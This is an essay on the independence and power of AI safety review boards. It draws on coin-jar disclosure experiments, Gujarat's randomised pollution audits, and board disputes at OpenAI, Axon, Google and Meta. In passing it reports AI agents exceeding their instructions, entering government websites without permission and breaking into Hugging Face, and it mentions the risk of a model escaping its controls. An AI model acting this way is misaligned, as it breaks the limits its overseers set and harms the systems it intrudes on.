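In theory, people who know about a tie will trust the advice less. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with six jars of coins and 147 students, divided into advisers and estimators. An adviser examined a jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. An estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and made her own estimate. She earned more the closer she came to the true value.

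Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more the further it exceeded the true value, which gave them a reason to mislead. In one version of the experiment the estimator knew nothing about this, and in another a note in large bold type under the suggestion told her. The jars held $18.16 on average, and these are the average results in Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*:

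| | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Amount above the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when estimators knew about the advisers' conflict of interest. Estimators seemed to trust the advisers a little less, and their estimates were about $2.50 further from the advice, but the advice had risen by $4. The estimators' errors grew by 30%. Their earnings also fell, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .052).

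The researchers offer two explanations. An adviser who expects the estimator to discount her suggestion may raise it to compensate. She may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. A later article, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), examined both mechanisms and again found that disclosure can lead advisers to give more biased advice.

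Cain acknowledges a flaw in the coin experiment. Even honest advisers guessed too low, so inflated advice sometimes brought estimators closer to the truth by accident. That may be why an undisclosed conflict did not increase their errors. Under disclosure, the average estimate was almost exactly right, but only because large errors in both directions cancelled out.

A second experiment, with 261 people, replaced the jars with four houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses, so an adviser who lied risked losing the estimator's trust. On average, advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to write out their conflict by hand suggested $255,000. Neither knowing the adviser nor having useful facts about the houses stopped the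 exaggeration.

Warnings may fail even when nobody exaggerates in response. Cain describes another test in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from someone who wanted an artificially high answer. Their answers still moved towards the figure, and the warnings made no significant difference. If a conflicted expert tells a review board that the risk is "about 1%", her colleagues' estimates may stay close to 1% even after they discuss her shares. They would do better to write down their own estimates before she speaks.

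Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that many of these experiments are unrealistic because they make it obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier result, but the argument fits AI reviewers well, since a reviewer with shares probably believes what she says. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran coin-jar experiments in which advisers had reputations to protect. They also conclude that disclosure can make things worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

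The effect could be much smaller on a real board, because a professional reviewer who signs a public report has more to lose than a student in the coin-jar experiment. Disclosure is also necessary for excluding shareholders, since the board's appointers need to know who owns shares. It is most useful to them before the appointment, and least useful as a substitute for deciding whether a reviewer should be on the board.

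### Protecting a reviewer's job

A reviewer is more likely to give bad news if the company can't dismiss her for it. A fixed term helps, provided the company can remove her only for a stated cause, such as leaking secrets, and someone else judges whether the cause is real. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* set one-year terms for its internal advisory group, but the chief executive appointed the members, so anyone who wanted a second term had a reason to please him. A single long term without reappointment would avoid that.

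Outside evaluators don't hold board seats, but a company can still decline to give them another assignment. Transluce's staff may be honest, but they are writing their first report on OpenAI while hoping for a second assessment, which is so far only an intention. OpenAI could remove this pressure by committing to both assessments from the start.

Long terms also have drawbacks. A reviewer who spends six years with the same engineers may come to see the model as they do, and a long term also keeps a lazy reviewer in place. Many auditing rules therefore require auditors to rotate. Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditors and the companies they audit, so that reviewers don't assess their next employer.

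### The Gujarat pollution audits

The best evidence on independence rules comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private audit firm each year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

India's pollution audit system already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms whose reports were inaccurate. Auditors also could not consult for the plants they audited, according to J-PAL's *Improving Industrial Pollution Regulations in India*, a summary from the research network behind the experiment.

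The market still rewarded bad work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* that a thorough audit cost 20,000 to 40,000 rupees (about $425 to $850 at the time). Plants and auditors told them that a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors probably never took all the measurements. Some of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their auditing business because they couldn't do accurate work at a profit.

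The researchers and the regulator then ran an experiment on 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. They kept 240 plants in the old system and randomly placed 233 in a new one for two years, 2009 and 2010:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee per audit | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year |
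| Re-checks of auditors' measurements | No routine re-checks | A random 20% of visits |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 52,500 rupees for the most accurate third of auditors and 35,000 for the least |

Staff from engineering colleges did the re-checks, usually within about a week of the audit. Auditors knew a re-check was possible but not when it would happen. The researchers also had some plants in the old system re-checked for comparison.

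Under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings for particulates (soot and dust) fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, compared with only 19% of the re-check readings. Auditors seem to have reported whatever number would satisfy the regulator. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), a news account, reports that 59% of plants were breaking the particulate limit, but standard audits led to citations for only 7%.

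Under the new system, 39% of auditors' particulate readings fell in that range, compared with 14% of the re-check readings. The bias shrank a lot but did not disappear immediately. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, auditors were 80% less likely to submit a false reading, and by the end of the experiment their readings were statistically indistinguishable from the truth.

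Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more accurately when the plant had not hired them. The old system had therefore led firms to misreport pollution that they could measure properly, and the experiment did not work merely by attracting more honest auditors.

The factories also emitted 28% less pollution than plants in the old system, mostly because the worst polluters cleaned up. Average biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution in water, was about half as high. Duflo and colleagues estimate the extra cost of auditing at roughly $580 per plant a year and the benefit at about $7,275. They call both figures tentative and couldn't rule out that the change had no net benefit.

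Because the researchers changed several things together, nobody knows how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone, though the re-checks and accuracy bonuses each seem to have had a separate effect. Under the old system, three-year limits and a ban on consultancy weren't enough while the factory still chose the auditor. The old system also shows the limits of the coin-jar experiments' hopeful finding about competition. Competition may keep an adviser honest when her client wants the truth, but Gujarat's factories were paying for favourable reports that someone else would rely on.

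Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors to factories across the state in 2015, using software that gives neither auditors nor officials any choice. Factories now pay a fixed fee for the audit. A company can therefore keep paying for its own review, as long as it doesn't control who does the review or how much they earn.

### Assigning and paying AI reviewers

The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own trade body, describes a different arrangement. It lists "independence of judgment" among the marks of a good assessment, but it has developers engage assessors at the times and depths they expect to be most useful. Factories in the old Gujarat system also engaged their own auditors.

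A central pool would be affordable. If each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord paid $15 million a year, the pool would hold $90 million, roughly the £66 million annual budget that Brundage and colleagues give for the UK's AI Security Institute. They also mention payment by insurers, regulators or business customers, but want more research before recommending a particular model. Insurers have good reason to want accurate assessments because they pay for losses. But an insurer can't lose more than it owns, so it may care less than the public about a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it.

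Random assignment is harder. Gujarat had more willing auditors than the experiment needed, while only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, by the same paper's estimate. A lottery among all of them could assign a specialist in deception to a biology test. Companies would also object to an evaluator who had just come from a rival. An independent body could instead list qualified teams for each subject, let the company object to one or two for stated reasons, and pick at random from the rest.

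Anthropic already has part of such a system. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. If the Trust uses this power, management doesn't have the final say over those reviewers. However, Anthropic itself selected METR for its embedded team. Infobae reports that when Anthropic announced that arrangement, it said outside evaluators needed expertise, financial and operational independence, enough access, and freedom to publish. These are good conditions, but Anthropic decides which evaluators meet them.

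Re-checking would also carry over only partly to AI reviews. A second inspector can measure the same chimney a week later, but no instrument shows whether a model is hiding its goals. A second team could still re-check the factual parts of a review, such as whether a survey count is right or a test result can be reproduced. A re-check might have caught the mistaken count in Anthropic's staff survey within days, instead of the two months METR took.

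Under Anthropic's arrangement, only the six embedded METR staff can see the material, and an agreement walls them off from their METR colleagues. This protects Anthropic's secrets but prevents anyone else at METR from checking the team's work against the original records. Anthropic could let one outside checker, under the same confidentiality terms, repeat a random sample of that work.

Duflo and colleagues discuss a cleverer way to check a checker, taken from economic theory. For example, a shop owner secretly adds $20 to the till to see whether the cashier reports it. Duflo and colleagues thought it impractical to make factories pollute more as a test, but testing AI reviewers this way would take little effort and do no harm. An independent body could plant a known error in a document that goes to reviewers, record whether they report it, and correct it before anyone decides on the release.

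### METR, Goodfire and OpenAI's safety committee

METR doesn't accept money from the companies it evaluates, so it avoids the main temptation the Gujarat auditors faced. But it still depends on those companies for access to their models. It would be more independent if they promised access for a fixed period, such as two years, and could end it early only for a breach of confidentiality.

Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor its training runs. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable if it wasn't bought. If this second-hand account is right, the refusal is better evidence of independence than any declaration. But OpenAI may make another offer, and a critical report from Goodfire could make that less likely. This matters little while Goodfire works mainly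 for OpenAI's researchers. Before Goodfire ever judges whether a model is safe to release, OpenAI should agree not to buy it for several years.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a tie that no ordinary exclusion rule would remove, because its members govern the Foundation that owns a significant share of the company. When OpenAI's value rises, the Foundation becomes richer and can do more charitable work, though the members don't profit personally. That may influence a conscientious director more than a greedy one. The members can't recuse themselves, because they all have this tie and it affects every release. OpenAI could let an outside body fill some of the committee's seats with people who aren't on the Foundation's board.

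### The auditor under the White House Accord

The White House Accord seems to let developers choose their outside auditors, and developers would presumably also pay them, as in the arrangement that Gujarat abandoned.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with reviews of very different quality. Her example is a firm that helps design a company's controls and then issues a favourable report on them. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on quality.

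As the article states, Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits. Minimum qualifications would probably help firms like hers and keep out cheaper or less established competitors. The gap she points to is still real, but her remedies leave the developer free to choose and pay its auditor. Gujarat had qualified auditors, a ban on consultancy and a regulator able to strike firms off, and still got false reports. The signatories could use one of their planned meetings on standards to set up a common fund and let someone else pick the auditors.

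## Whether companies follow their review boards

Even when a board's members are competent, independent and well informed, the company may be free to release a model over their objections. A board can have one of four levels of power:

| Level | What the board can do | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommend for or against release | Ignore the recommendation without telling anyone |
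| Demand a public answer | Publish its objections and require a reply | Release the model, if it is willing to explain why |
| Delay | Hold up the release until a deadline passes or the company meets set conditions | Release the model later |
| Forbid | Refuse the release altogether | Change the model, or try to change the board's powers |

A review board's track record is better evidence of its power than its charter is. An advisory board can have more influence than its charter suggests if the company fears that members will resign in public, and a board with a veto can have less if managers decide which models it reviews.

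### The Deployment Safety Board at OpenAI and Microsoft

The closest precedent for a joint board in frontier AI is the Deployment Safety Board, through which OpenAI and Microsoft reviewed new models before release. The two companies had different engineers and customers, but both stood to gain from a launch, since Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and used its models in products such as Bing. No full list of the board's members seems to be public, so it is unclear whether it included anyone from outside the two companies.

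Much of the evidence about how the board worked comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk accused OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. Musk founded xAI, a competing developer, so he had a commercial reason to make OpenAI look careless.

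Rosie Campbell testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to the website NeuronFeed. Campbell joined OpenAI's AGI readiness team in 2021 and left in 2024 after the company disbanded it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the deployment as one of the red flags that led OpenAI's nonprofit board to briefly fire Altman in 2023. Windows Central reports that Altman had not shared information about the test, and that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

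OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. That comparison is irrelevant to whether Microsoft ran the test too early.

If Campbell is right, one of the two companies behind the board went ahead without it. This may have been poor communication rather than defiance, since a product team in a company as large as Microsoft may not know that a board exists. Either way, people seem to have been able to forget or skip the board's approval. The companies could have made this harder by keeping each new model out of live products until the board had recorded its approval.

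The second dispute is about whether a later model needed the board's review. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Tasha McCauley, a director when Altman was fired, gave a similar account and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4. The website Sarkari Forms places the model's launch in India, but may have confused it with the earlier Bing test.

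Murati's testimony concerns what Altman told her, and it doesn't establish that the model was released without review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, claimed that the model was. Piedmont Exedra reports that he presented this to an expert on nonprofit governance as a fact he expected to prove, and the expert replied that a board could not accept such conduct. The expert's job was to say what the facts would mean if they were true, so his answer isn't evidence that they are. Murati testified under penalty of perjury, which is a good reason to take her seriously, but she now runs a competing company.

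A review board should decide for itself which models need review, rather than leave that decision to the chief executive or the company's lawyers. If the company decides, it can avoid review by calling a new model a minor update. Any exemption should be in writing so that a colleague who hears about it can check it.

### Axon's ethics board and the armed drones

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an advisory ethics board of experts in technology, policing and privacy. The arrangement worked fairly well for about four years. After the board raised concerns about facial recognition, Axon banned the technology on its body cameras, according to The Markup (2023). An advisory board can therefore change what a company sells, at least when the company is willing to take its advice.

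The board then spent more than a year on a proposal to put Tasers on drones. Axon wanted a narrow pilot in which police would use the drones only where they might keep officers from firing a gun. The members voted 8 to 4 against the pilot, according to Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members*. They understood that Axon might go ahead anyway.

Policing Project's *Project ION Key Takeaways* reports that, before refusing, the board considered the safeguards Axon was willing to adopt. It had also commissioned a review of research on whether Tasers increase the use of force, which found mixed evidence. The majority still worried that armed drones might lead police to use force more often, and that police would deploy them disproportionately against Black people and other marginalised groups. The four members in the minority also had a reasonable case, since a drone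 used instead of a gun could save a life.

A few weeks later, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much broader plan to use Taser drones against mass shooters, which the board had never considered. The board's chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had "begged" Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, not to announce the plan before consulting the board, as its operating principles required. Nine members resigned, and Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) accuses Axon of bypassing its commitment to consult them.

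Smith said he believed the drone could save lives and should be part of the public conversation about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Axon paused the project within days of announcing it. The company said in a statement that it had meant the announcement to start a conversation, according to Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022).

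Axon went ahead despite the board's vote, but paused almost immediately after the public dispute. The threat of resignation gave the advisory board more power than its charter did, but members can resign only once, and those who leave have no say in later decisions. By September 2023, when The Markup revisited the dispute, Axon had bought a maker of military drones.

The Policing Project is Friedman's own organisation, so its documents give the departing members' side. Even so, Smith's defence of the drone doesn't answer the complaint that he announced it without consulting the board. An AI company could do the same by getting a board's opinion on a limited trial and then announcing a much wider release. To prevent this, the board's approval should state who may use the model and for what, and any wider use should require a new review.

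### Google's council and the Bard assessment

Google announced an outside council on advanced technology in 2019 and closed it a week later. Its members included Kay Coles James, the president of a right-wing think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of a drone company, whose appointments met strong opposition. Google said the council could not work as intended in the climate of the time. The council closed before it could judge a product, so the case is not evidence of whether Google would have followed its advice. But it shows that a company can quickly abolish a board it created, even when the board has done nothing the company objects to.

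Managers can also change reviewers' advice before it reaches the people who decide. In April 2023 The New York Times reported that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had recommended against releasing Bard, the company's chatbot. According to its unnamed sources, a manager removed that recommendation and played down the risks. The manager said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and listed further risks.

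Both accounts could be partly true, because a manager may correct real errors and soften the conclusion in the same edit. Google could have avoided the dispute by sending decision-makers the original assessment with the manager's comments attached. A review board should send its findings directly to whoever decides on the release, and nobody else should be able to edit them.

### Binding rulings and recommendations at Meta

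Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions on whether particular posts stay up on Facebook or Instagram, and non-binding recommendations on the company's wider policies. This makes it a useful test of whether binding decisions work better than advice. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two of the board's members, counts more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. It reports that Meta has been bound by the decisions and has adopted about 75% of the recommendations "either whole or in part".

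If Meta adopts three quarters of its board's recommendations in full or in part, it is hardly ignoring the board. But the figure is the board's own count, reported by two people with an interest in the board's success, and "in part" could mean anything from a nearly complete reform to one small change. The figure also gives every recommendation the same weight, so Meta could reach 75% by accepting 225 easy recommendations out of 300 and refusing the 75 that would cost it a lot of money.

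The binding power covers the decisions that matter less to Meta. Restoring one deleted post has little effect on the company, while changing the rule that led to its deletion could affect millions of posts. So the contrast between the two powers doesn't show that Meta would obey a binding ruling with larger consequences for the company. A release decision at an AI company is much more like a change of policy than a ruling on one post, because a refusal could cost the company months of revenue.

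The recommendations still carry more weight than private advice, because Yoshino and Lemos's model of oversight requires the company to respond to them publicly. This requirement is the second level of power, and it suits AI companies well. If a board objects that a biology test was too easy, the company must either improve the test or publish its reasons for relying on it. Other experts can then judge those reasons, and the company would look very bad if its only reason were a rival's upcoming launch. The company could still use confidentiality to avoid explaining itself, so the board should be able to say publicly whether the unpublished part of the answer satisfied it.

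Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust, which is meant to stop the company from punishing individual rulings by cutting the budget. Yoshino and Lemos recommend that AI companies go further by giving their boards funding that the company cannot revoke and members on fixed, staggered terms whom it can remove only for cause. They also want the board to control its own membership, which would protect it from the company but may lead it to keep choosing people who share its blind spots.

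### OpenAI's committee and the power to delay

When OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board. It gained a role in delaying releases that September, but accounts of this power differ. According to OpenAI's announcement, the committee shares the authority to delay releases with the full board. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, writes that the committee can halt a release, but its chair, Zico Kolter, told him that it can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

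The difference between requesting a delay and ordering one would matter in a real dispute, because a request might go to managers who want to launch, or to the full board, which could side with them. Kolter may have been politely describing a power that everyone at OpenAI understands to be binding. A published rule on what happens when managers refuse a request would make clear whether the power is binding.

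Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Confidentiality helps members speak frankly and keeps weaknesses in the company's safeguards from becoming public. But OpenAI could disclose how many releases the committee reviews, delays and changes each year without revealing anything about the models. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the committee prevents bad releases or approves everything.

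In 2026 OpenAI held back models several times, which gave it several occasions to credit the committee:

- On 7 August it paused some work on Astra, then unreleased, because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* describes this as one of the first times an AI developer publicly held back a model over security.
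- On 18 August Altman announced a pause in some reinforcement learning. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had always promised to act if models' abilities outpaced safety work. OpenAI says the pause lasted two weeks, though it kept some larger runs on hold and restarted the main one on 28 August under new safety requirements.
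- In late September it paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission.
- On 28 September it said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks but did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

Neither OpenAI's statements on these decisions nor the press reports about them seem to credit the committee. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra to concerns among OpenAI's researchers. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* (Israel National News) reports that OpenAI concluded the model had failed the company's own safety requirements.

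The committee may still have encouraged or even demanded the pauses. Company leaders make these decisions under its oversight, so it would be normal for managers to announce them even then. Alternatively, the researchers may have raised the problem and managers agreed, leaving the committee nothing to do. Both explanations fit the public record, so the pauses are poor evidence for or against the committee's power.

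The pauses are better evidence that a company can stop itself without an outside board forcing it to. This counts against the view that AI companies will always put a launch first. But most of the pauses came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face or entered government sites, when the danger was obvious and the press was watching. GPT-6.1 Astra is a more encouraging case because OpenAI held it back after internal testing. But OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra and two smaller GPT-6 models, so it still had something new to sell. Holding back a model would be harder for a company that had no other new model and was about to be overtaken by a rival.

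The committee's power also depends on what it finds out. Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic, especially if Kolter's group could hire its own staff. Without its own staff, the committee's four part-time directors must rely largely on what managers tell them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and told ETV Bharat that research leaders for each type of risk now report to Jain. If that works well, the committee may be as well informed as before, but all the specialists' findings now pass through one manager before they reach the committee.

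### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can also bind itself by promising to stop under certain conditions. In earlier versions of its safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that promise in the February 2026 rewrite and no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic defends the change by arguing, as it does for marginal risk analysis, that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. That may well be right, but the new policy leaves Anthropic free to continue when competitors are close, which is when commercial pressure on safety decisions is strongest and the old promise would have mattered most.

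Anthropic had written the promise into its own policy, so it could take it out. Yoshino and Lemos argue that a board should apply standards the company can't change for day-to-day convenience. They suggest drawing these from a charter, a set of public commitments, or an outside source such as international human rights law. An AI board would also need technical standards, because human rights law doesn't specify how hard a test of a model's hacking abilities should be. A simple safeguard would be to let the company change a standard at any time but apply the new one only to models whose training begins after the change, so that managers couldn't weaken the standard for a model that was about to fail.

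### What a powerful board costs

A board with veto power can do more damage by mistake than an advisory board, whose bad advice companies can ignore. Wrongly blocking a release deprives people of a useful model, and even a justified delay is expensive. OpenAI writes that securing its research environments after the Hugging Face incident brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI has an interest in showing how much it has sacrificed for safety, but idle researchers and computers plausibly cost it a great deal.

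Wrong objections do much less harm if board members can only delay a release than if they can forbid it. In the earlier example, at least one of five members wrongly objected to 23% of sound safety cases. If any member can forbid a release, the public loses 23% of the safe models. If an objection instead delays a release for 14 days, safe models are late by about three days on average (0.23 × 14 = 3.2), and all of them eventually come out. However, an unsafe model also comes out after 14 days unless the company fixes it or someone else steps in.

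Another cost is the ground that a careful company may lose to a rival with no board. Suppose its model would cause 10 serious incidents per million users without a review and 5 with one, while the rival's model causes 20. If the review delays the launch and a share *s* of the company's users move to the rival, the average is:

5(1 − *s*) + 20*s* = 5 + 15*s*

Without the review there would be 10 incidents per million users, so the review makes people safer only if fewer than a third of the careful company's users leave. There would be 8.75 incidents per million if a quarter left, and 12.5 if half did.

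These numbers are invented, and the calculation suits only harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. It doesn't suit an AI model that might escape its controls or help one person build a biological weapon, because a single release could be enough for disaster. Even if the rival releases its model, holding back the careful company's model removes one of the two dangers. The argument about losing ground to a rival is therefore weakest for catastrophic risks, which AI companies cite most often when they make it.

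Few users are likely to switch over a delay of several days, and a board can shorten the delay by starting its review during training. But a board that reviews only one company will always face the objection that the company's rivals are not waiting. A joint board covering all the large developers would largely remove this objection, since they would all wait for the same reviewers.

A veto could also change how people treat the board. Employees may be frank with an adviser but consult a lawyer before talking to someone who can cancel a year of their work. Managers would have more reason to fight over board seats. These risks don't rule out a veto, but a more powerful board needs stronger rights to information and stronger protection for its members.

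### Whether only law can make a review binding

A contract can oblige a company to obey an outside board without any new law. But the company negotiates the contract, and can decline to renew it and then hire a more agreeable board. Rivals that never signed such a contract have no such obligation. For these reasons, many people think only law can make reviews binding and apply them to every developer.

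OpenAI's committee already has some support from public officials. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements that allowed OpenAI to reorganise its business, O'Brien reports. OpenAI promised to put safety and security decisions before financial considerations. Kolter got a seat on the nonprofit's board and the right to observe all meetings of the company's board. He said the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. They still help, because a promise to two attorneys general is harder for OpenAI to withdraw than one on its own website. But Calvin warned that the commitments might "just be the words on paper".

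California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is little for a company with billions in revenue, but the law still turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. If a company's framework gives a board the power to delay releases, ignoring the board could be illegal. However, companies write their own frameworks, so they can avoid this duty by not mentioning a board. The law may even discourage them from making strong promises.

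Illinois goes further by requiring an outside audit. An auditor can report that a company skipped its own procedures, but does not usually decide whether the company may release a model. The law would also need to settle who picks the auditor. Gujarat's compulsory audits were unreliable until factories stopped choosing their own auditors.

Government vetting before release would come closest to a binding review. In 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying their most advanced models. Compulsory testing alone is not a veto, because a government could run the tests without having the power to act on the results. Alex Goryachev writes on his website that OpenAI has already committed to testing Astra with government agencies and selected safety organisations before wider deployment.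 However, a company can drop a voluntary commitment like this one when it becomes inconvenient.

The usual reply is that governments are too slow and have too few experts. Yoshino and Lemos, who support legislation, accept that by the time lawmakers deal with one generation of technology, companies have moved on to the next. OpenAI introduced three GPT-6 models in September 2026 alone. An agency that needed two months to review each model would soon have a backlog, and it would have to compete with AI companies and outside evaluators for the same few hundred specialists.

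This is a good argument against having civil servants do every review, but a weaker one against giving reviews legal force. A law could require approval from a qualified board, specify who appoints its members, and leave the technical work to the board. The agency would then need only enough experts to check a sample of the boards' reviews. Developers could pay for these checks through a fixed fee, as drug companies help pay for reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration.

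Such a law would also have to specify what happens if the board misses its deadline. If silence counts as approval, an overworked board will let through models it hasn't had time to examine, and a company could cause the delay itself by submitting too many documents to review in time. Treating silence as refusal means the same board will hold up harmless updates for weeks. The law could treat silence as approval for minor updates and as refusal for any model that may have crossed a dangerous threshold, as long as the company doesn't decide which category a model falls into.
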